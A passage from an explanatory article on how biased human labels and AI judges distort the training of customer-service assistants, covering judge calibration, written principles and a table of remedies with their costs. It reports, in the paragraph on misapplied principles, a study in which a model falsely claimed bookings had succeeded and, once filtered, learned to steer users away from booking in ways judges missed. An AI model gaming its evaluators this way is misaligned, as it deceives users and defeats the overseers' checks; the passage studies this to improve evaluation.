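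Calibration can introduce the same bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction that estimates from a human-labelled sample how often the judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones. In one test it treats people's preferences as the truth. Suppose 500 of 1,000 replies really fix the customer's fault, and a perfect judge approves exactly those. Hurried raters approve 450 of the good replies and 250 of the bad ones. Measured against the raters, the judge accepts only 64% of "good" replies and rejects 83% of "bad" ones. The standard correction is

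corrected share = (judge's approval rate + rejection accuracy − 1) / (acceptance accuracy + rejection accuracy − 1)

= (0.50 + 0.83 − 1) / (0.64 + 0.83 − 1) ≈ 70%.

The correction has replaced the judge's right answer, 50%, with the raters' wrong one. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes a different calibration method and similarly warns that the method inherits the limitations of the human labels it relies on.

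Developers can use written principles instead of hurried labels. A developer can tell the judge to prefer the reply more likely to stop the fault from returning, even if it takes longer, or to reject any answer that gives a dose of lisinopril without a warning about kidney disease. The judge can apply such a rule to millions of answers, and outsiders can read the rule and object to it. But the judge cannot learn from a principle whether a particular customer's fault came back, and a principle cannot cover a danger that its author forgot. If a call-centre manager writes "resolve the issue efficiently", the principle reintroduces the handle-time target.

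The judge may also misapply the principles. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists known biases of AI judges, including a preference for long answers and answers with citations, even fabricated ones. Williams and colleagues tried several AI judges as filters for their training data, including one given written principles, and none was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the judges to detect. Their judge was GPT-4o-mini, and current models would probably catch more of this.

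### Cost, delay and remaining bias

The costs and delays in this comparison are rough estimates, since they depend on the work and on what records a company already keeps.

| Remedy | Main cost | Delay before training | Bias that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected rating time | Paid hours away from customers | Hours or days | Raters want an assistant that makes their own work easier |
| Raters with no stake | Hiring and training people who know the work | Days or weeks | Raters lack context or hurry for other reasons |
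| Labels withheld from managers | A separate quality team | Almost none | Targets still shape clicks made during the work |
| Separate questions and reward models | Up to twice the price per answer | Days | One impression colours both judgements |
| Convenience as a cap or tie-breaker | A good measure of welfare | Almost none | Convenience decides when welfare scores are close or tied |
| Extrapolation to zero pressure | Thousands of labels under random targets | Weeks | The curve is wrong, or unhurried raters are mistaken |
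| Real outcomes | Linked records and follow-up of silent customers | Days to years | Nobody records the harm |
| Simulated outcomes | A simulator and more reading time | Minutes per label | The simulator misses a rare danger |
| Affected people's ratings | Surveys and follow-up calls | Minutes to months | People reward what pleases them or do not answer |
| AI judges with written principles | Expert time to write and test the principles | Minutes | The judge or its principles repeat earlier mistakes |

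A developer can apply the expensive remedies to a sample of labels rather than all of them. It could ask unhurried raters with no stake in the result to compare a thousand pairs of replies, then spend a month tracking the customers who received them. That sample could determine the shared level that Ferrara and colleagues' method leaves open and calibrate an AI judge for the remaining millions of replies. It should include many cases in which the quick answer might do serious harm, because a random thousand may involve hardly any patients with kidney disease.
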